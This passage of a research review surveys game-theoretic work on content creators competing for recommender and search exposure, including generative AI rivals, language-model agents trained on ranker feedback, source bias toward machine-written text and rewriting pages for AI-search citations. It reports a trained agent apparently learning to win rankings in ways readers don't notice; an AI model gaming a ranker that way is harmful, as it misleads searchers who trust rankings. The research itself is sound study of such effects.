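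Each payment equals what the user would lose if that creator's item disappeared. Without the first creator, the user's welfare would fall from 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.30 to 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.95, a loss of 0.35. So any change that raises a creator's profit raises total welfare, after production costs, by the same amount. Creators who keep making profitable changes therefore raise welfare until they reach a pure equilibrium. They may stop at a state that no single creator can improve but that several could improve together, so Yao and colleagues' result guarantees that the best outcome is an equilibrium, but not that creators reach it. In the game with one popular topic and many niches, every pure equilibrium is the best outcome.

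In simulations with ten creators, backward rewards gave higher welfare than paying for exposure or engagement, on both artificial data and MovieLens. Most of the gain went to users with minority tastes. On the artificial data, satisfaction among users in the largest group stayed about the same. The advantage shrank when the simulations penalized creators for moving away from the content they preferred to make.

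None of this evidence comes from a platform, and the rule would be hard to explain to creators, whose income could collapse because somebody else improved. It would also give low-effort imitators a lot of power. If a user sees one item and a rival posts an equally good copy, both creators earn nothing, whereas exposure pay would split the reward. The original creator may then leave the topic. The rule is meant to move creators out of crowded topics, but in this case it rewards originality poorly. Yao and colleagues leave open how the rule would work with errors in the scores or a fixed budget.

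### Steering creators towards neglected users

A platform can also change how much each user counts toward creators' rewards. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* considers creators who improve in small steps and see only their own results, as creators often do. In one simulation, one user sits at the centre of a map, four sit at the compass points around it, and five creators move among them. The creators could satisfy everybody by taking one user each, but two settle at the centre, two take one outer user each, and the fifth stays between the other two outer users, because it would lose too much of the central user's attention by moving closer to either. When the platform halves the reward for serving the central user, all five users get a creator.

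The general method lowers a group's weight when its members are satisfied and raises it when they are not. Each round, the platform multiplies the weight by e^(−αs), where s is the group's average satisfaction and α sets the speed. If α is 0.5 and two groups have satisfaction of 0.8 and 0.4, the less satisfied group's weight grows 22% relative to the other's each round. The platform can use these weights to adjust creators' pay, the temperature, or the number of creators whose content competes for each user. In simulations, changing the number of creators worked best, and raising the temperature gave the least steady results.

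The three-week live test on a short-video platform used the number of creators. Each arm paired 3% of the platform's creators with 3% of its users, and users saw only videos from creators in their own arm. Creators therefore faced the new rules with their whole audience, which avoids the main weakness of ordinary A/B tests. The test applied only to new videos. Each user was normally eligible to see the 1% of these that matched them best, but the platform relaxed that limit for groups with high weights.

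Likes per view rose by 1.13%, views of new videos by 0.76%, and the number of topics each user watched by 0.71%. The five largest user groups gained 0.43% in likes per view, while the smallest groups, which made up about a quarter of traffic, gained 1.36%.

The paper takes these gains as a sign that many creators began making videos for niche groups. But the test did not change anyone's pay, and the gains could also have come from showing existing kinds of videos to better-chosen users. Direct evidence on creators is weaker. The number of active creators rose slightly among those with over 1,000 followers and by 0.06% among the rest, but neither figure shows what they made. Topics that the platform showed more often also had more new videos, but the correlation was only 0.2, and either could have caused the other.

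### Only the best, or anything but the worst

A platform that can't pay creators differently can still decide how much exposure each rank receives. As Golrezaei and colleagues found, showing only the best item maximises the quality users see, but sharing exposure equally among all but the worst raises the average quality of submissions when the cost curve is steep (β above 1). The trade-off becomes severe when there are many producers. These are the results for 100 producers when doubling quality quadruples its cost (β = 2):

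| Share of exposure | Average quality users see | Average quality of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Best item gets everything | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Best item gets half, and the rest except the worst share the other half | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| All but the worst share equally | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a single winner, most producers have little chance of winning and barely try. Equal shares give everyone a reason to make a little effort, which is efficient when each additional unit of quality costs more than the last. If cost rises less than in proportion to quality (β below 1), concentrating the reward is more efficient. When cost is exactly proportional to quality, every rule that gives the worst item nothing produces the same average quality.

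For a platform that cares about both measures, Golrezaei and colleagues proved that the best rule always has the form of the table's middle row. The top item gets at least as much exposure as any other, the worst gets none, and the rest get equal shares. The size of the top share depends on the cost curve and on how much the platform values each measure. Golrezaei and colleagues suggest that average quality matters to a platform because it affects users' trust and the platform's reputation. In the example, though, equal sharing improves the catalogue's average quality but cuts the quality of what users see by 85%.

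## A cheap generative producer enters against human creators

In the contests so far, every producer paid for quality, but a generative AI can supply content for almost nothing. A common model of such a rival is the Tullock contest, in which producers share a fixed amount of attention in proportion to their output, so even a small producer gets some. Output combines how much a producer makes and how good it is. If a human's output is 3 and an AI's is 1, the human gets 75% of the attention.

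### One human against free content

Let the audience's attention be worth 1 in total, let the AI's output stay at a, and let the human pay c for each unit of output x. The human's profit is

x/(x + a) − cx

One more unit of output wins the human a/(x + a)² in extra attention. The human keeps adding units until this gain falls to c, so the best reply is

x = √(a/c) − a

| AI output | Human output (c = 1) | Human's share of attention | Human's profit | Human output if c = 2 |
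|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 29% | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A weak AI rival makes the human work harder, because a human with no rival could take all the attention with very little effort. The human's output peaks when the AI's output is 0.25, then falls because each extra unit wins less attention. The human's profit falls throughout, even while their output is rising. The human stops producing when the AI's output reaches 1/c, where c is the human's cost, so creators with higher costs stop at lower levels of AI output. With a cost of 2, the human stops at 0.5.

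The human stops producing entirely only if every unit costs the same to make. If the first few units cost almost nothing, as they do for someone who would post a little for fun, the human would produce less and less but never stop.

### When the AI depends on the people it displaces

In the example, the AI's output stays the same whatever the human does. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead makes it depend on human work, because generative models learn from what people make. If humans produce s in total, the AI's output is αsᵇ, where α measures how efficiently the AI uses human work and b, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the AI's output improves as humans produce more.

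Suppose two humans each have a unit cost of 1. Without an AI, each produces 0.25. If α and b are both 1, the AI always matches the humans' combined output and takes half the attention. The humans compete for the other half, so each produces 0.125. If the AI made ten times their combined output, each would still produce about 0.02. Neither would stop producing, because the AI's output shrinks along with theirs.

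Yao and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one pure equilibrium, provided the AI improves with human content at least as fast as the audience grows. With a large audience and many creators, the AI can reduce total human output only by a limited factor, which depends on α. They regard this as closer to symbiosis than to conflict. But that conclusion depends on the AI getting worse as soon as people make less. A model trained on years of past work keeps what it has learned, so the game looks more like the first example, in which people can leave.

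In another version of the model, any creator can use the AI for free instead of working by hand. The creators with the highest costs switch to the AI. On a single topic, an equilibrium of this form always exists under a mild condition, and nearly everyone switches if the number of creators grows much faster than the audience. Yao and colleagues simulated 100 creators whose costs varied up to tenfold. As the AI improved, total human output and earnings fell, but each remaining human produced and earned more, because the humans with higher costs had switched. With the strongest AI, the remaining humans could earn more on average than the creators using it. Several equilibria were possible, and creators in the middle of the cost range might either switch or keep working by hand.

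In a separate simulation, an AI competed with human creators on five topics with very different amounts of traffic. When the AI was weak, humans concentrated on popular topics. Once it was strong enough, they moved towards niches, where the AI was a weaker competitor because it had less human work to learn from.

Creators' choices may never settle in the model if they divide their effort among several topics and can also switch to AI. In an example with two creators, A switches to AI, and B produces less because the competition is stiffer. A's AI now has less human work to draw on, so A goes back to working by hand. B then switches to AI and the same thing happens with the roles reversed, so the cycle never ends.

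This cycle occurs only if B's slacking quickly damages A's AI, which is unlikely when the AI has a large stock of older material. The model also assumes every AI user produces the same amount, although AI content is free to produce and a real user could post a thousand items as easily as one.

### Ranking for satisfaction and the volume of content

The ranker also affects how much people make. Yao and colleagues' model of creators who choose only how much to produce, described earlier, is a Tullock contest in which the ranker adjusts each creator's output for how well it matches the user. Creator i's share of a user's attention is

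xᵢ e^(βwᵢ) / [x₁ e^(βw₁) + … + xₙ e^(βwₙ)]

where w is the match, between 0 and 1, and β sets how precisely the ranker follows it. As the sport and chess example showed, precise matching satisfies users but reduces output.

A platform that measures only satisfaction would miss the loss, because satisfaction is the average match of what users see and stays the same if every creator halves its output. Yao and colleagues add half the volume of content to satisfaction and tune β to maximise the sum. In simulations with 1,000 users and 200 creators, this raised the combined score by more than 20% over nearly deterministic matching. The best settings explored more for users who liked many creators about equally and less for picky users.

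The size of this gain depends on how much the platform values volume. In the model, all content is also of similar quality, so more of it is always better. That assumption is harder to defend once an AI can supply any volume for free.

In the one-human example, this ranker's precision can also protect human output. Let c and the AI's output both be 1, and let the human's match with the audience be 0.5 higher than the AI's. If β is 0, the human produces nothing. If β is 2, each unit of AI output counts 0.37 as much as a unit of human output, and the human produces 0.24. If β is 6, human output falls to 0.17 because the human can win attention with less output. A platform that added exploration to encourage creators could therefore drive people out if the extra attention went to AI content.

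### Producers who share a model

Creators who switch to AI may all use the same tool. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models how this affects variety. Each producer gets one item from an AI tool, and producers who get the same kind of item split its value. Producers can make the tool's answers more or less random by rewording the prompt or changing the settings, but they can't change which answers it favours. If the tool favours sport over chess, nobody using it can get chess more often than sport.

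Suppose a sport video is worth 3, a chess video is worth 2, and there are two producers. A producer with no rival would always make sport. If both made sport, they would split its value and get 1.5 each, so either could do better by switching to chess and getting 2. In the equilibrium where both use the same odds, each makes sport 80% of the time, and the total value of the topics covered averages 3.6 out of a possible 5. The audience would be best served if each made sport 60% of the time, which would raise that average to 3.8.

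Raghavan proved that this pattern is general. The equilibrium becomes more varied with more producers or a heavier penalty for duplication, but it is never more varied than the best outcome in which all producers choose content with the same probabilities. Competing producers achieve at least half the value that coordinated producers could.

Sharing a tool also limits producers who take different roles. If one producer always makes sport content, the other would like to make only chess content, but can do so at most half the time with the shared tool, so the average value is 4. A second tool that favoured chess would let that producer make chess content every time, raising the average value to 5.

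Raghavan tested these ideas with Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. Six small open models played 25 rounds, and players who gave the same answer split the point. The equilibrium level of randomness in a model's answers rose with the number of players, as the theory predicts. Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time when playing alone and Phi-3.5 only 68%, but Phi-3.5 did better against many rivals because its less obvious answers were more often correct. When players could choose between the two models, most chose Phi-3.5 if there were enough players.

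An experiment with images gave a similar result. Players chose among four image generators to match 30 app icons from text descriptions, and the image closest to the original won. As the number of players grew, they spread across more generators and their images became less alike, but the images were still more alike than was best for users.

The theory is most open to challenge on how much prompting can change a model's output. Raghavan tried eleven prompts on each model in Scattergories, including some that asked for answers nobody else would think of. Rankings of answers differed much more between models than between prompts, and a clustering program grouped the results by model without error. But the prompts and answers were short, and a generative agent with its own notes, audience data and record of past results could steer the same model much further.

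Having more models to choose from does not necessarily help either. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that each adopt one model from a shared pool. Users go to the platform whose model suits them best, and each platform earns its share of users multiplied by its model's score with them. Producers choosing an AI to write with face a similar decision.

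In their example, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users, A and B. Model 1 scores 0.90 with group A and 0.35 with group B, and model 2 scores 0.85 and 0.80. The platforms adopt different models, each group goes to the platform it prefers, and average welfare is 0.85. When a third model is added, both platforms adopt it and average welfare falls to 0.84.

A third model that scored 0.91 with group A and 0.77 with group B would have this effect. The platform serving group A adopts it for the extra 0.01. The platform serving group B switches too, because it earns 0.40 by keeping model 2 and 0.42 by adopting the new model and splitting all the users with its rival. Group A gains 0.01 and group B loses 0.03.

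Wei and colleagues also found cases with no pure equilibrium, in which platforms keep changing models. Their example relies on extreme sensitivity to quality, since everyone in group A abandons model 1 over a difference of 0.01. If some users stayed out of habit, the platforms would have less reason to converge.

### Paying for what the AI rarely makes

A platform that can't tell AI content from human work can still use money to keep people creating. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models creators with different tastes within one subject, such as pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball. Each creator either pays to make a picture to their own taste or posts a random AI picture for free. A picture earns more when few others serve the same taste.

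The mix of content matches demand only if the AI's output matches the audience's tastes exactly. If the AI's output comes close, every creator uses the AI, because serving a neglected taste doesn't earn enough to cover the cost of working by hand. Chaimanowong proposes a flat bonus for every item whose revenue passes a threshold. The items that pass serve neglected tastes, which the AI rarely hits by chance, so most of the bonus money goes to human work and no AI detector is needed.

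Suppose half the audience likes one style and half likes another, and the AI puts 95% of its output into the first style. Suppose also that making a picture by hand costs exactly what its creator would earn if supply matched demand. With the revenue curve from the paper's examples, the second style makes up 15% of all content without a bonus. A bonus worth 73% of the production cost can raise that share to 35%, and the human share of all content from 11% to 31%.

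The bonus may still lose the platform money. In this example, it raises total revenue from 93% to 99% of the maximum. A platform that keeps 45% of revenue gains about 3 of those points but pays out about 14 in bonuses. Even a tiny bonus pays for itself only if the platform keeps about 65% of revenue or more, and Chaimanowong puts the usual share at 30 to 45%. Chaimanowong proved that moving the content mix closer to demand always raises revenue, but the most profitable threshold can be one at which nobody gets a bonus.

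The scheme also relies on AI users posting whatever the AI happens to produce. An agent that could see which pictures got the bonus would ask for more like them, and the bonus would go to AI content in the neglected style. The niche would still fill up, but human creators would lose their protection.

### Paying creators to share their work

A platform with its own AI can instead pay part of the AI's revenue to the people whose work it uses. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models creators who choose how good their work is and whether the platform's AI may use it. The AI competes with the creators in a Tullock contest, and its quality is α times the total quality of the shared work. The platform pays a fraction ρ of the AI's revenue to the creators who share their work, in proportion to what they contribute.

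A creator gains by sharing if ρ exceeds

own quality / (own quality + others' quality + α × others' shared quality)

Sharing strengthens a competitor that takes attention from everyone, and a large creator bears more of that loss. Suppose three creators have qualities of 6, 3 and 1, α is 1 and ρ is 0.5. If nobody shares, the largest creator's threshold is 0.6, which is above ρ, so it withholds its work. The other two have thresholds of 0.3 and 0.1, so they share. Their sharing lowers the largest creator's threshold to 0.43, so it shares too.

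The AI takes half the attention and returns half of that, so each of the three creators ends up with three-quarters of what it would have earned if nobody had shared. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off.

With many creators, each has little influence on the AI, so even a small ρ can be enough for everyone to share. But if creators have identical costs, total quality rises with ρ, so a platform that pays only the minimum needed for everyone to share gets lower total quality than one that pays more. In simulations, a stronger AI lowered that minimum but raised the ρ that was most profitable for the platform.

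The platform has this reason to be generous because, in the main model, only human content attracts users and the AI diverts them. If AI content also attracted users, the platform would lose less by letting human work decline. The platform must also accurately measure how much good work each person contributed.

When creators write with AI that draws on other people's work, one creator's effort can improve a rival's content. Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026) show in *Content Creation with Spillovers* that neither proportional sharing nor winner-takes-all guarantees a pure equilibrium in this setting. They propose that the platform set a maximum share of attention for each creator in advance and give each creator that share multiplied by the quality of its work. A rival's improvement then doesn't reduce a creator's attention. Leftover attention goes to no creator, much as Ben-Porat and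 Tennenholtz's Shapley mediator sometimes shows the user nothing.

This rule always has a pure equilibrium that is at least as good for every creator as any other, but creators may get stuck in a worse one. Suppose two creators each have a maximum share of 0.5, and full effort costs 0.3. A creator working at full effort produces quality of 0.4 if the other makes no effort and 1 if the other also works at full effort. Working alone earns only 0.2, so neither wants to start. If both work, each earns 0.5 and keeps 0.2 after costs. The platform would also have to know whose work helps whom. Even with that knowledge, Ohayon and colleagues proved that finding the best shares is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case is unlikely to exist.

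## Language models as competing authors in search rankings

Theoretical models of AI competing with human creators assume that producers respond sensibly to their rewards. Researchers at the Technion, a university in Israel, have observed how authors actually respond to a ranker, first in competitions among students and then in competitions where language models replaced the students.

*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) describes the rules of several student competitions. Each game has one search query (or a few versions of it) and a ranker whose workings the students don't know. Every student starts from the same example of a relevant document. In each round, the students edit their documents, which can have at most 150 words, and see how the ranker orders them before editing again. They earn bonus course marks for ranking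 well.

### Why losing authors copy the winner

Raifer and colleagues, who ran the first of these competitions in 2017, found that students who lost a round tended to copy from the winning document, and showed that "mimicking the winner" can be an equilibrium. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) summarises the conditions. The ranker must have a single peak, meaning one ideal document, with others scoring lower the further they are from it, and the competing authors must not know where the peak is.

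Suppose documents lie on a line from 0 to 10, and the ranker favours those closest to an unknown peak. A's document is at 2, B's is at 6, and B's ranks first, so A can infer that the peak is above 4. If A moves to 7, it wins only if the peak is above 6.5. If A moves to 5, it wins only if the peak is below 5.5. Copying B guarantees a tie as long as B doesn't move, and winners in these competitions rarely change their documents much. If a tie splits the prize, copying leaves A at most half the prize short of what the best choice in hindsight would have won, while any other move could leave it the whole prize short. Copying therefore minimises A's largest possible regret.

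This strategy is cautious and not always the most profitable. If A treated every peak between 4 and 10 as equally likely, it would do better on average by moving slightly past B, to 6.1, where it would win about two times in three.

When every loser copies the winner, the documents converge on whichever one happened to win early. Goren and colleagues observed this herding among students in 2021 and warned that it can reduce the amount of relevant content on a topic. Producers in Hron and colleagues' exposure game also converge on one point, but they do so because they know the ranker rewards it, whereas here past rankings are their only evidence of what the ranker rewards.

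### Replacing students with language models

Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, built a simulator, later renamed LEMSS, in which language models act as the authors. Each competition had 30 games on commercial queries, each with four or five agents and 30 rounds. In every round, an agent received the rules, the query, its current document, some recent ranking results and an instruction to stay close to its original document. The "listwise" prompt included the full rankings from the last two rounds, while the "pairwise" prompt included only pairs of documents and which of each pair had ranked higher. Another version told agents not to copy.

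The three rankers were E5 and Contriever, which compare the embeddings of the query and the document, and BM25, which counts matching words and gives rare words more weight. The agents in each competition all ran the same small model, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and differed only in persona, such as a professional writer or an English teacher.

Mordo and colleagues compared two of these competitions with one among students, using E5 as the ranker and four authors per game in all three:

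| | Students | Llama 3.1, pairwise | Llama 3.1, listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| Distinct documents out of four, over the first seven rounds | 3.8 | 3.75 | 3.6 |
| Wins by a game's best author, relative to an equal share | 2.62 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Documents grew more alike in all three competitions, and the agents' documents were more alike than the students'. Mordo and colleagues conclude that language models herd more than people do, but the evidence for this is fairly thin. Exact copying was rare in every group over seven rounds, and the winning documents of successive rounds were converging faster among the students, whose competition stopped early. The agents were four copies of one model, so some of their similarity probably has nothing to do with ranking. Raghavan's model likewise predicts less variety when producers share a tool.

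The win counts support this reading. If each round's winner were random, the luckiest of four authors would win about 1.8 times an equal share over seven rounds and about 1.4 times over 30. The students' figure is well above chance, which suggests that some students were more skilled or tried harder. The agents' figure is what we would expect from four equally good authors.

The agents changed their documents less and less over the rounds, unlike producers in the models that cycle forever. How similar the final documents were depended mostly on which language model the agents used. In games with five Gemma 2 agents, only about half the documents were distinct by the end, while Llama agents copied less. The prompt had a smaller effect. Listwise prompts led to more copying than pairwise ones, probably because they show an agent more of what won. Changing the ranker made almost no difference.

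The comparison involved only two author models, and all three rankers scored each document separately on how well it matched the query. An agent that copies whichever document ranked first will behave much the same under any such ranker, so the result provides little evidence about rankers that penalise copies.

Telling agents not to copy kept more documents distinct, but people who graded the top documents mostly found them slightly worse and less relevant than those produced without the instruction. Copying makes documents more alike, but it also spreads good content.

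Editing also brings smaller gains when everyone does it. Nachimovsky and colleagues took the final documents from student competitions and ran four more rounds in which four automated agents edited their documents and a fifth never changed its own. The unchanged document's average position was between 2.79 and 3.45, depending on the ranker and on who wrote the queries, where 3 is the middle of the five positions.

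### Training an author on a ranker's feedback

The agents in these competitions learned about the ranker only from their prompts. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, trained the models themselves on rankings, a method they call reinforcement learning from ranker feedback. The version that worked best goes as follows:

1. Five copies of a model compete on each of 450 queries under one ranker.
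2. From an early round of each game, the researchers save the prompt, the top-ranked document and the bottom-ranked document.
3. They train the model to make the top document more probable and the bottom one less probable, given that prompt.
4. They fix the trained model and enter it in 30-round games on 50 new queries against four untrained agents.

Step 3 uses a variant of direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train models on pairs of better and worse answers. For each pair, the basic method minimises

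loss = −log σ(β × [Δ_top − Δ_bottom])

where Δ is how much the logarithm of a document's probability has changed since training began, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the top document's Δ rises to 5 and the bottom one's falls to −5, the loss drops to 0.31. The model never sees the ranker's scores, only which document came first and which came last.

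In a "static" alternative, the model writes one document and revises it five times without rivals, and the ranker picks the best and worst revisions. These are the shares of rounds that the trained agents won with listwise prompts, where an equal share would be 20%:

| Trained agent | Against untrained copies of the same model | Against other untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, static | 58% | 29% |
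| Mistral, trained on competitions | 75% | 60% |
| Gemma, trained on competitions | 54% | 34% |
| Qwen, trained on competitions | 49% | 33% |
| Llama, trained on competitions | 59% | 24% |

Mistral was the weakest of the four models before training. The first column makes training look somewhat more effective than it is, because four identical opponents split the remaining wins. In one-on-one games, the trained Mistral agent won 72 to 74% of rounds. In the second column, Llama did no better than its best untrained rival.

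Opponents partly caught up by learning from the rankings. Against other models, the static Mistral agent won 50% of first rounds but only 22% of last rounds. The agent trained on competitions kept its lead, winning 68% of first rounds and 66% of last rounds. Three people also judged whether each document was relevant. On average, 1.83 of the three found an untrained agent's first document relevant, compared with 2.73 for the trained agent's. By the last round, the averages were nearly equal, at 2.77 and 2.80, yet the trained agent still won about two-thirds of the games. More likely than not, it had learned to write in ways that raise its ranking but that readers don't notice, although a three-point scale can also miss real differences in relevance.

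The strategies the agents learned were partly specific to the ranker they trained on. The Mistral agent trained on E5's rankings won 60% of rounds when E5 ranked the documents, but only 27 to 29% under Contriever, BM25 and a version of E5 trained on relevance labels. An agent trained on Contriever's rankings did much better under unfamiliar rankers, winning 44 to 58%. Mordo and colleagues suggest that strategies learned from some rankers transfer better than others, but a publisher can't tell in advance which rankers those are.

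A further test measured content drift by having an agent revise documents from a student competition once, then having a separate model check what share of the new sentences followed from the original. "Promotion" is the number of places a document gained as a share of the most it could have moved.

| Author | Promotion | Faithfulness to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B, untrained | −0.36 | 0.35 |
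| Mistral 8B, trained | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, untrained | −0.12 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, untrained | 0.30 | 0.94 |

The students' faithfulness to the original was 0.79. Training helped the small model rise much further in the rankings without making its text less faithful, but it was still much less faithful than the students. Two of the three larger models, Llama and Gemma, rose as far without training and were about as faithful as the students, or more so. The third, Qwen, fell in the rankings and was less faithful than the students, though more faithful than the small model. Low faithfulness may therefore be mostly a weakness of small models, and current models are far stronger than any of these.

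Documents were more varied in games with one trained agent, because that agent kept changing its text while the others made small edits. As the researchers added more trained agents, the documents generally became more alike, and the ranker's scores for them did not rise significantly. A publisher gains from being the only one with a trained agent, but loses that advantage if every publisher has one.

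### Whether rankers favour machine-written text

Authors would have another reason to use a language model if rankers preferred its prose. Researchers test for this preference, called *source bias*, by having a model rewrite human passages without changing the meaning, then mixing both versions and seeing which rank higher.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers, which are models that find passages by comparing embeddings, on 14 datasets. Five had been trained on relevance labels, which record the passages that people judged to answer a query. Each of these five favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets, though not every difference was statistically significant. The other eight had mixed preferences. One of them, SimCSE, favoured human text on 13 of the 14 datasets. After training on MS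 MARCO, a large collection of labelled queries and passages, it favoured machine text on 13.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced source bias in four retrievers trained on MS MARCO, but found no consistent preference in retrievers without that training. This contradicts earlier studies that described the bias as a general feature of neural retrievers. Before training, for example, Contriever ranked the right human passage first for 27.7% of queries about scientific claims and the right machine-written one first for 22.7%. After training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. But training on MS MARCO reduced the bias in a version of E5 that had strongly favoured machine text on the same scientific-claims dataset.

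The cause of this bias is less clear. Huang and colleagues suggest that it comes from the relevance labels used in training. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more predictable, word by word, than the rest. Machine-written text is also more predictable than human text, so a retriever that learns to associate predictability with relevance would favour it. But across 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between predictability and score was only 0.02 to 0.03. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability using the retrievers' own internal representations and found that it matched relevance about as often as chance. Predictability alone therefore seems a poor explanation, though the labelled passages may share other features with machine text. Huang and colleagues found that the shift in a retriever's embeddings from irrelevant to relevant passages is similar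 in direction to the shift from human to machine-written ones. Removing that component from the embeddings reduced the bias, as did choosing training examples in which relevant and irrelevant passages were similar in style.

*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that word-matching rankers such as BM25 instead favour documents that use words in proportions closest to the query's. These are usually human-written documents when people write the queries, but the preference weakens or reverses when a language model writes them.

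For rankers that are themselves language models, the match between author and ranker seems to matter most. Nachimovsky and colleagues measured promotion for different pairings:

| Author | Ranked by Gemma | Ranked by Llama | Ranked by E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Gemma | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Llama | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Each model did best as an author when the ranker was the same model. The researchers chose each agent's best settings for each ranker, which somewhat inflates the agents' figures. The agents were also trying to rank highly, so the table doesn't separate any preference for machine-written text from the effect of writing to rank well.

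Studies of language models as judges have reached different conclusions about whether they prefer machine-written text. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that a judge gave rewritten documents no higher relevance grades than the originals, even though the judge and the rewriter came from the same model family. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) analysed over 94,000 judgments of summaries and found that all but one of the judges it tested preferred machine-written summaries more strongly when they shared fewer phrases with the human-written ones. Judging summaries is a different task from ranking search results, and AI search engines that write an answer and cite pages may behave differently from both summary judges and search rankers.

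When a ranker is trained on relevance labels, having a language model rewrite a page can raise its rank without changing what it says. That would make writing more alike in style even if authors kept their own topics and opinions. The simulator's rankers had no such training, so its results don't reflect this incentive. Retraining rankers could strengthen it. When Xion and Nejdl trained retrievers on machine-written passages, the retrievers came to strongly favour machine text, and a search engine that learns from a web full of such text might do the same.

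### Diversified results as a lever

A search engine can discourage copying by rewarding variety in its results. Diversified rankers fill a page one place at a time, scoring each remaining document partly on its relevance and partly on what it adds to the documents above it. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) studies what authors would write for two such rankers. In the model, each author earns the value that users get from its document, given the document's place on the page.

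The first ranker, xQuAD, rewards *coverage*, meaning how well a document serves interests that the documents above it have left unmet. For example, if a pure sport document is at 0, a pure chess document is at 1, and half the users want each, then a document's match with a user is 1 minus the squared distance between them. An even mix at 0.5 matches everybody at 0.75, which leaves a quarter of each group's interest unmet. Because both groups are equally underserved, the best second document is another even mix, and so is the best third. Reinman and colleagues proved that whenever tastes are symmetric in this way, every author's best choice is to write the average document, whatever the others do. All the authors therefore write the same thing, even though the ranker is supposed to reward variety.

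The second ranker, xMMR, rewards novelty, meaning how different a document is from those ranked above it. A copy earns its author nothing, so identical documents can't be an equilibrium. With two authors, an equilibrium with different documents always exists.

With three authors, the game can lack a pure equilibrium under either ranker, in which case the authors would keep rewriting their documents. Under xQuAD, this happens when three-quarters of users want one thing and a quarter want another. Under xMMR, it can happen even when tastes are symmetric.

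As a remedy, Reinman and colleagues propose ranking each document solely by the value users would get from it in the next free place, and its author earns that same value. They proved that a pure equilibrium then always exists. In it, the author whom the ranker favours in a tie writes the best single document, the next author writes the best addition to it, and so on. In simulations with two to ten authors who improved their documents step by step, every run reached an equilibrium.

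How much variety this produces depends on the value being measured. With novelty, no two authors write the same document in equilibrium. With coverage, all authors still write the same document when tastes are symmetric. If 60% of users want sport and 40% want chess, the first author writes a document at 0.4 and the second at 0.6. A third author would also choose 0.4. This outcome is stable and the documents are not all identical, but nobody writes one for people who want only chess. Reinman and colleagues checked only whether documents differed, not by how much.

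The proofs also assume that authors know exactly how the ranker works, compete for a single query and care about users' benefit instead of clicks. Authors who don't know the ranker resort to imitation, which stops working under a novelty rule. According to Reinman and colleagues, a 2025 study by Mordo and others found that diversified results reduced herding. The simulator's three rankers differed from those in that study and the proofs. They ignored how similar documents were, so the simulated competitions don't show whether language models would stop copying if copies ranked lower.

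## Rewriting pages to be cited by AI search

The rankers in the student and language-model competitions order whole documents, whereas AI search engines such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity cite only a few of the pages they read. According to *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), citations are now the main path from an AI answer back to the original pages. Publishers rewrite their pages to earn these citations, and a growing industry called generative engine optimisation sells advice on how to do it.

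### How AI search picks its sources

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviews 45 studies and describes AI search as a chain of steps. The engine decides whether to search the web, retrieves pages, ranks them and writes an answer that cites some of them. A page has to get through every step, so its chance of being cited is the product of its chances at each one. Suppose an engine searches the web for 70% of questions, retrieves a certain page in 10% of those searches, and cites it 30% of the times it retrieves it. The page then appears in 2.1% of answers. A rewrite that raises the citation rate to 45% but cuts the retrieval rate to 6% lowers that share to 1.9%. Martinez describes a test on 171,003 documents that had a similar result. Rewriting the main text of pages to attract citations made them about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results, and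 their citations fell by 6%.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about US home internet to three engines every day for 90 days, then replayed the questions to see what ChatGPT did before it answered. ChatGPT turned each question into about four search queries, consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those it ranked 11th to 20th. Every page it cited came from its own search, and 97% of the pages it retrieved were not in Google's top 50 for the same queries.

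It is hard to rewrite a page to be cited by AI search because citations vary between runs and depend partly on things outside the page. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same question twice on one day, the two sets of search queries overlapped by only 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first in the list and in 43% when it came last. It also ranked products with identical descriptions differently when it was given their brand names. Chen and Koudas tested small models through the engines' APIs, so the consumer products may behave somewhat differently.

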